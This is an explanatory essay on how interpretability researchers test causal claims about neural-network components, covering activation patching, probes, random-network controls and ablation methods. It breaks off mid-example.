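# Criteria for identifying causal mechanisms in neural networks through intervention tests

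## Networks, interventions and what is meant by a mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little, over many examples, until the function's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. Nobody specifies how the finished network should solve its task, and usually nobody knows how it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the network's internals. Researchers in this field often claim that a particular part of a network is the mechanism for a particular behaviour, such as picking out the right name or refusing a harmful request. Whether such a claim is true depends on what "mechanism" means and on what happens when somebody changes that part.

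Researchers who study neural networks have far more complete access to their subject than most scientists do, yet they still do not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers know every weight, make exact observations, can repeat experiments perfectly, and can alter any quantity inside the network at any moment. Millière and Buckner (2024) add in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that even a complete and correct description of a language model as one giant composite function would not explain why the model behaves as it does in any particular context.

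### How a transformer scores the next word

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a piece of text and returns a score for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For common names the difference rarely matters.) Take this sentence:

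"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They have studied it mostly in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, and have traced the model's behaviour on the task to a circuit of attention heads.

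The network begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each word and its position. In GPT-2 small each vector has 768 entries. These vectors then pass through twelve layers, and each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block overwrites what it receives. It computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at a given position is therefore a running total, which the field calls the residual stream, and after twelve layers it equals

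h₁₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₀ is the starting vector and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer k added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, derive this sum and call it central to the whole approach, because it splits the computation into contributions from separate components. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The split is less clean than it looks, though. Each term depends on the terms before it, so changing a₃ also changes everything from m₃ onwards.

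Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for that position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and a fourth matrix converts this sum back to the size of the running vector. At the last position of the example sentence, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary", and so carry information about that name to the position where the network must produce an answer.

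MLPs work on each position separately. They compute

m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself, for instance by turning negative numbers into zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the activations of the block's neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Roughly speaking, attention routes information, and MLPs transform it and supply stored facts.

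After the last layer, the network compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every word in its vocabulary. This gives each word a score, called its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For the example sentence, the natural measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John" equals e raised to the logit difference, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as likely as "John". A change that raises or lowers both logits equally doesn't affect the difference, which is useful for studying how the network chooses between the two names. However, the measure can miss some damage, because a damaged network that now prefers "the" to either name can still have the same logit difference as before.

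### Observing an activation and setting it

An activation h is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. A researcher can run the network on many sentences and record h and the output y each time. This gives p(y | h), the distribution of outputs among runs where h had a given value. The researcher can also intervene by pausing a run after the network computes h, replacing h with another value h′, and letting the rest of the network continue. The resulting distribution of outputs is p(y | do(h := h′)).

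A neuron's activation can predict a network's answer without having any effect on it. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Suppose a neuron is always strongly active when the repeated name is "John" and silent when it is "Mary". Its activation then predicts the answer very well, but if no later component uses its output, overwriting that output does not change the answer.

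The new value h′ often comes from a second run. The example sentence is the base, and the source is a variant in which Mary gives the drink ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), so the answer is "John". Copying an activation from the source run into the base run is called activation patching. Other experimenters set h to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, warn that this choice strongly affects which components appear influential. They measure influence by the indirect effect, a quantity from causal statistics that equals the chosen measure in the ordinary run minus the same measure after the intervention. If the logit difference is normally 3 and patching one head lowers it to 1, that head's indirect effect is 2.

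All this is exact because a network in use is a deterministic causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are internal activations and Y is the output. An intervention replaces part of this system and leaves the remaining equations unchanged. Zeroing a neuron fixes its value for every input, while replacing a group of neurons with a simpler formula changes the rule but gives a result that still depends on the input. Once the input and the intervention are fixed, nothing random remains, so the probabilities above are frequencies over a set of inputs. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) treats networks in the same way, but cautions that the causal model describes only the computation and does not imply that the network has learned what causes what in the outside world.

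In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one quantity reveals about another. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes something, for example by doubling a price. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different. Information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one.

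Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say so for the conditions of the test, but may not call the activation *the* refusal mechanism or claim that it will hold up against new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim states what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can test the effect of a stated value of h′ by rerunning the model on the same prompt with the activation overwritten. But if the question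 concerns a concept, such as what the model would have done had it registered the request as harmful, the researcher must first know which h′ corresponds to registering it as harmful.

### Philosophical accounts of mechanism

The word "mechanism" had a long history before interpretability adopted it, and the field draws on several accounts at once. The best-known modern account comes from the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver, who in 2000 described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) identifies four ingredients in this account and its main rivals: a phenomenon, parts, causal relations among the parts, and organisation. The phenomenon comes first because it determines what belongs to the mechanism. A mechanism in GPT-2 small is therefore always a mechanism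 for something particular the model does, such as completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

Organisation is the part of a mechanism that is easiest to leave out of an interpretability claim. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping grains changes nothing. A clock's parts do their work only in the right places and in the right order. A transformer resembles both. The contributions to the running vector add up like the masses of the grains, so it is easy to rank the heads by how much each adds to the logit of "Mary". But a head in layer 9 may make its contribution only because a head in layer 5 has already marked "John" as the repeated name, and the ranking does not show that dependence.

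Under James Woodward's account of causation, as Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. Activation patching normally lets all later components respond to the change, so it measures the combined effect on the output through every route. To test for a direct cause in Woodward's sense, the experimenter must also hold the later components at their old values. A head can have a large effect in ordinary patching but none in this stricter test if it affects the output only through other heads.

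A cause of a behaviour is not necessarily part of the mechanism that produces it. Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, which gives good grounds for counting a part as a component if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and engaging the whole in that behaviour changes the part. For a head in a network to pass, patching it should change the answer, and changing which name the sentence repeats should change what the head computes. A by-product that varies with the sentence but affects nothing fails the first condition. The fixed table of word vectors fails the second because it is the same for every sentence, even though the network needs it to produce any answer.

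Baumgartner and Gebharter object that mutual manipulability is incoherent because interventions on a whole are "fat-handed". A proper intervention acts directly on only one thing, but a whole is nothing more than its parts, so any intervention on the whole also acts directly on the parts. Network experiments mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter manipulates the input, which comes before both the component and the behaviour. The top-down half of mutual manipulability then shows only that the component responds to the input, which is also true of many components that don't contribute to the behaviour.

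In causal modelling, "mechanism" has a less demanding sense. It means a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects, like f₂ in the small network above. Every layer of a neural network is a mechanism in this sense, and researchers already know all of these functions. When researchers announce that they have discovered a mechanism, the interesting claim is that the layers together compute a simpler function over larger and more meaningful quantities.

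### What interpretability researchers mean by it

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four senses in which the field uses the term "mechanistic interpretability". Two are cultural, with one referring to a community and the other to interpretability research as a whole. The other two are technical. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, while the narrow one covers only research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the model's intermediate representations. The narrow sense therefore excludes studies that only test behaviour or that describe internal patterns without intervening on them.

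Some researchers set a stricter standard, requiring a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by locating an earlier "A" and what came after it. This is a mechanistic finding in the narrow sense, but meeting the end-to-end standard would also require explaining how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting the next one. They note that most early work in the field would not meet this standard.

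Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from input to output. They regard finding such chains as the field's main task, but count any study of internal components as part of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They require a mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself (not any chatbot or tools built around it), refer to things that really exist in it, trace the causes step by step without gaps, and be open to refutation. They also distinguish two standards that are often conflated. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods, so their outputs alone would not show which one was running.

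Researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that it has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the network's learned structure. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real level, and Williams and colleagues expect the same of networks, where mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms and the useful level depends on the purpose. The two views are closer than they first appear, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that one can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision. Whatever level a researcher chooses, the explanation can still be wrong, because the proposed parts may not do what it attributes to them.

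The claim "this head is the mechanism" can be true under one definition of a mechanism and false under another. A single attention head computes a function, which is enough for a causal modeller, but it is never a full pathway from input to output, which some definitions require. The features shared by most of the accounts suggest defining a mechanism as a repeatable internal computation that experimenters can intervene on and that produces a behaviour through organised parts.

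"Repeatable" means that the claim concerns a type of computation. A full record of the numbers GPT-2 small computes as it processes the sentence about Mary and John would describe only one event. To claim a mechanism is to claim that the same computation, perhaps "find the name that occurs twice and favour the other one", also takes place when the sentence is about Tom handing Alice a book in a park. Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should require this, since historians speak of the mechanism that led to the First World War. For interpretability, the reason to require it is practical, because people want to know what the model will do on the next input. The regularity need not be perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading Machamer, Darden and Craver as requiring only that the mechanism would probably do the same again under the same conditions. The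 philosopher Beate Krickel instead requires that, when the phenomenon occurs, this mechanism is typically what was acting. That is a harder test for a network to meet, because it may have several ways of arriving at "Mary".

Some published work is designed to describe single events. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that uses a whole dataset of similar prompts to find the components behind a capability from research that traces how a model reached its output on one prompt. The second kind of result can be accurate about its prompt and still reveal little about a repeatable mechanism.

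"Intervenable" means that an experimenter can set the part without directly changing the others. Later parts may change as a consequence, and usually should. This condition fails in some ordinary cases, even though an experimenter can overwrite any number in the network. The attention weights of a head at one position sum to one, so an experimenter can't raise the weight on "Mary" without lowering another weight, unless they accept a set of weights that the network could never have produced. An activation that no ordinary input would produce is called off-distribution, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

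### Which parts to intervene on

Neurons are among the easiest units to intervene on, because each is a single number defined by the architecture and a computer can go through all of them in turn. Neurons inside an MLP are also arguably natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. By contrast, the running vector's individual entries are no more natural than mixtures of them, since one could rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. Even inside MLPs, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, setting it to zero interferes with the response to all three. Intervening on single neurons therefore assumes that the network's concepts line up with its axes. Using groups of neurons weakens this assumption but leaves many more candidates to test,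 since n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups.

Attention heads are few (GPT-2 small has 144), and their work is intelligible: they move information from one word to another. However, their outputs are vectors, and one head can do several jobs with different parts of its vector. Removing a head can also cause later heads to compensate, so the measured effect may understate what the head normally does. Treating heads as the units of a mechanism relies on the hypothesis that a division engineers introduced for convenience matches a division of labour that arose in training. The coarsest unit is an entire layer. As Mueller and colleagues observe, all the information in the model passes through it, so replacing a full layer's activations with those from another input has the same result as feeding in the other input.

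A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons. If φ is a vector of length one, the strength of that direction in an activation h is the number φᵀh, and an experimenter can patch it alone by replacing h with

h′ = h + (φᵀh_source − φᵀh) φ

which leaves everything at right angles to φ untouched. Directions often correspond to concepts better than neurons do. But there are infinitely many of them, so finding a good one takes some kind of training, and the training may construct a direction that works as a control without being what the network itself uses. Barez and colleagues make the related point about refusal: a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only place where the model represents refusal, or the whole of it.

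According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than their activation vectors have dimensions. If so, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. Moving an activation by c along a unit direction φ changes its reading along another unit direction ψ by c times ψᵀφ, which is nonzero unless the two are at right angles. Setting one feature would therefore directly change some of the others, so whether a feature is "intervenable" becomes a matter of degree.

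Williams and colleagues note that "feature" sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment, and sometimes to whatever inside the network represents that property. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation. Experimenters can overwrite only the vehicle, so they need separate evidence to show what its content is.

Sparse autoencoders are the field's main tool for finding features in bulk. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that may contain many thousands. To intervene on a feature, an experimenter changes its coefficient and writes the altered sum back into the model. The sum never reproduces the original activation exactly, so the experimenter must also decide what to do with the remainder. Ayonrinde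 and Jaburi stress that using a sparse autoencoder means accepting the theory that features are sparse and combine by addition. Joshi and colleagues add that training produces one sparse description of the activations, which is not guaranteed to be the only one.

Paths and circuits include connections as well as components. A path is a route from one component to another, for instance from a head in layer 5 to the query of a head in layer 9. Intervening on it means that the later head receives an altered version of the earlier head's output while every other component receives the normal one. This is feasible because the running vector is additive, so one can subtract a single component's contribution from the input to a single later component. The intervention also puts the network in a state that no input could produce, where the same head has two outputs at once. A circuit is a set of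 components together with the connections between them, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a description of a mechanism. Under the stricter definition in the glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the circuit must also reproduce the model's behaviour entirely on its own. Testing a circuit involves making many interventions together and deciding what to substitute for everything outside it. The hypothesis being tested is which components and connections belong to the circuit, and there are many possibilities, since 14 attention heads alone form 16,384 subsets.

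Interventions can also target a network's weights. Olah (2022), in the informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares understanding a network to working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to the contents of its memory. A weight is easy to change, but the change applies to every input and position, so it is hard to confine to one behaviour. A single weight also has no evident meaning until one knows what the activations it connects represent. Researchers who look for larger components of the weights, such as simple transformations that sum to a full matrix, have to assume that the matrix really divides that way.

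### Mattering to the output and having a known role

Suppose that setting one head to zero reduces the logit difference on the example sentence from 3 to 0. The head matters, but this single result is consistent with several explanations of what it does. It might carry the name "Mary" to the last position. It might detect that "John" occurs twice and pass that information to another head, which carries "Mary" to the last position. Or it might add the same vector on every input, with no information about names in it, and later components might malfunction without that vector. Mueller and colleagues make the general point that finding influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding.

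A component's causal role is what it computes, and claims about that role have consequences that claims about importance lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The activation must also be able to misrepresent, so that patching in the activation from an input that has the property should make the model treat an input without the property as though it had it. The last condition is the most useful for distinguishing the candidate roles. If the head signals which name occurs twice, then patching in its output from the sentence where Mary gives the drink should make the network answer "John", a specific and predictable mistake. A head that adds the same vector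 every time would produce no change under that patch, even though zeroing it ruined performance. Distinguishing the detector from the carrier requires further inputs on which the two proposals predict different answers, such as a source sentence with other names in it.

Tests of such claims examine four properties. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing its contribution makes the behaviour fail, whatever job the component was doing. It is sufficient if supplying its contribution produces the behaviour while the rest of the network is neutralised. It is substitutable if the network behaves as the proposal predicts when something that does the proposed job takes the component's place. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise by comparing a network with a simpler algorithm. The component's role persists if the same intervention has the same effect on other inputs,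 in other contexts, at other stages of training, and in other training runs or models. Persistence across training runs cannot be assumed. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that all tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and found circuits of two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

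## What observation alone can show

Necessity, sufficiency, substitutability and persistence all concern what happens after somebody changes a network. Many interpretability results come instead from running an unchanged network on ordinary inputs, recording its activations and looking for patterns, which is work on the lowest of Pearl's levels.

### Probes, top examples, labels and attention patterns

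A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they compute wᵀh + b and predict that the property is present when the result is positive. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers train similar classifiers on brain scans. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that a simple model can recover the property from that layer on similar inputs. Barez and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude more than this. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

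Another common method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most. If the top twenty are all photographs of dogs, very strong activation is associated with dogs in that dataset. The neuron may still respond moderately to other things, which the top twenty would not reveal.

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to inspect, so researchers use language models to label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second model then used only this description to sort 100 passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't, and its accuracy was the label's score. Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but doesn't confirm what the feature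 does in the network.

Attention patterns are closer to the computation, since the network itself uses the attention weights. But we can't tell from a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" what the value vector at that position contained, or whether any later component used the result. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* cites several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads with little visible effect on performance.

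### A perfect probe on a useless unit

Suppose a network has an input x, equally often 0 or 1, and two internal units that both copy it. Only one of them feeds the output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, y = h₁

A probe reads x from h₂ with 100% accuracy, and h₂ also predicts the output perfectly. Yet setting h₂ to zero doesn't change the output, while setting h₁ to zero makes it wrong whenever x is 1. When we observe h₂ = 1, p(y = 1 | h₂ = 1) is 1, but when we set h₂ to 1, p(y = 1 | do(h₂ := 1)) is still one half.

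More data would not help, because h₁ and h₂ are equal in every recorded run. A probe that sees both units can compute ah₁ + bh₂ with any weights that sum to one, and all these probes are equally accurate. They differ only when used to intervene. Adding c(a, b) to the activations (h₁, h₂) changes the output by ca, which is c for the probe (1, 0) and zero for the probe (0, 1). In this example, inspecting the connections would also show which unit affects the output. That seldom works in a real transformer, where nearly every activation has some nonzero connection to later components.

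### Studies that separated encoding from use

The dispute began with image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues then fixed units at zero and measured the damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in networks that classified small colour photographs, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

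*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected to measuring damage by overall accuracy, because a network that completely loses one of 1,000 equally common classes drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. When damage was measured class by class, a unit's selectivity predicted its importance reasonably well. A review from the same year, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reported that the correlation between selectivity and the worst damage to any one class had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

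*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) stresses that redundancy complicates both results, because removing one unit does little if others carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by training new networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks don't need selective units and sometimes do better without them. This finding is about what networks have to learn, so a network that did develop selective units may still rely on them.

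In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which a property such as tense could not help. In one set, every sentence was in the past tense. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this set with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from word vectors learned in earlier training. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly equal and above chance.

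Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task, in which a network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe identified which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance, though the c was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed what their probes had found in BERT, a Google model that predicts words from context. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's activation vectors, deleted the directions it used from every vector, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until the classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control,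 they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label), % | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before, % | After deleting the property, % | After deleting random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
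| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily found phrase boundaries in BERT, but BERT did just as well without that information, which suggests it wasn't using it. The evidence of use is clearest for coarse part of speech, because removing it hurt performance while the random control did little harm. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence of anything, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion did almost as much harm.

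Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but six properties are too few to rule one out. BERT could also see the word it was predicting in these runs. When they hid that word, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random control did, so the model may use phrase boundaries a little after all.

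### Chance findings and random networks

A search across many components will find some correlations by chance. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small for a correlation with some property and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. If no head is related to the property, about seven will still pass. Among the model's 36,864 MLP neurons, the expected number is about 1,840. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives roughly 0.00035 for the heads.

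In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on a BERT with random weights, where an uncorrected search over 300 film-review sentences found components that correlated with sentiment. A correction for multiple tests removes that artefact, but not the harder problem that random networks can contain real and easily readable information about their inputs.

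Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and was then tested on them. In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each word. The labels separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

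The features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature for one token is easy to label, and random layers can preserve it because the token's identity is already in the input. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average label score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

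Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder but not the network. They first kept the autoencoder's directions loosely tied to their random starting values, letting each turn by up to 37 degrees. Labels then scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment identified it with 0.69 accuracy, against 0.72. With the directions completely fixed, reconstruction became much worse, but in one comparison the best single feature still matched the ordinary autoencoder's 0.70. Their dictionary held 73,728 features, and they argue that with so many, some will match a concept by chance.

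*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making the random network a routine statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of a trained BERT model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies with random weights. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the coordinates of places. A probe on the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

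Such a control tests whether training added something beyond what the architecture and the input already supply. Keeping the trained word vectors, as in the experiment on places, makes the test stricter than replacing them. Neither version tests whether the network uses the information. In the toy network, h₂ could be a copy that training created and random weights would never produce, and it would still have no effect. Conversely, a network may depend heavily on part-of-speech information that random layers would have passed along just as well.

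### Whether a probe forecasts an intervention's effect

Several studies from 2026 compare probes with interventions directly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a probe for truthfulness on Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those ranked most important to the model. Removing features that appeared in both sets flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped it in 6% of cases, and removing random features did so in 1%. The probe therefore picked out important features better than chance, but it was a poor guide by itself. Combining it with statistics on how the features activate identified considerably more of the features that mattered.

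Part of the problem is how people train probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, tend to use features that fail under intervention. One of its tests probes Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". Earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answer, so if a probe's direction doesn't change it, the problem is with the probe. The toy network suggests why a penalty can matter. When many probes fit equally well, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one training produces, so a penalty can affect the result.

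Choosing where to intervene by decodability can make a model less accurate. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that this method lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems from 40.8% to 23.6%, while selecting heads by how much they shift the scores for the next token improved accuracy. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with up to 77% accuracy, but intervening along the probe's direction gave no control over the falsehoods the model produced.

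An intervention can fail even when the network uses the information, because it may push in the wrong direction or produce a state the network cannot process. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no causal conclusion either way from its steering experiment, because the experiment failed a check set in advance.

### Why researchers observe first

Observation is cheap. Recording every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences takes 1,000 runs, whereas zeroing each neuron in turn on the same sentences takes nearly 37 million. It is sensible to look first and then intervene on the most promising candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work of this kind from its demands, since the purpose is to generate hypotheses. A negative result can also be worth more than a positive one, as Ravichander and colleagues note: if a property is absent from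 a layer, later layers cannot get it from there. (A linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, so the absence needs some care to establish.)

Prediction is enough for some purposes. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Such a probe can be used to flag likely falsehoods even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. It also shows that a model may have the information needed for a correct answer even when it answers wrongly. However, the correlation may not last. In the toy network, a monitor attached to h₂ works perfectly until further training changes h₂. Because the output never depended on that unit, the network's behaviour would not reveal that the monitor had stopped working.

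## Tests of necessity and sufficiency by removing and restoring parts

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can read from one of its parts, researchers remove the part's contribution, or supply it where it was missing, and see how the output changes.

### Four ways to remove a part

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, because later layers still need some vector as input. There are four usual choices for this value.

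Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later layers may rely on a constant part of the output, and zeroing removes that constant along with any information about the input sentence.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studies sentences like the one about Mary and John, averages over sentences with the same wording but three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the ablation was meant to remove.

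Resampling ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, so the replacement is a value the network actually produces. A single draw may happen to help or hurt performance, so researchers average over many draws.

Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(network with h := a)]

Here L is the network's error on an input and E is the average over inputs. Zero and the mean are also constants, so on the same data neither can do less damage than a*. The damage that remains comes from losing the information in h, and a badly chosen constant can't be to blame. (All four methods can still produce off-distribution activations, which affects how far one can trust the result.)

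### Patching in both directions

Activation patching can remove a contribution or restore it. In this example, the clean input is the usual sentence, in which John gives the drink, and the corrupted input is the version in which Mary gives it. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one.

Copying a head's corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity. If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the patch has moved it a third of the way to the corrupted run's value of −3. Copying the head's clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the difference rises from −3 to 2, the patch has moved it five sixths of the way back to the clean value. Sufficiency here is relative to what the corrupted run still supplies, such as the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next.

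The two fractions can disagree because parts combine in different ways. Consider an OR gate with two internal units:

y = 1 if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1, and y = 0 otherwise

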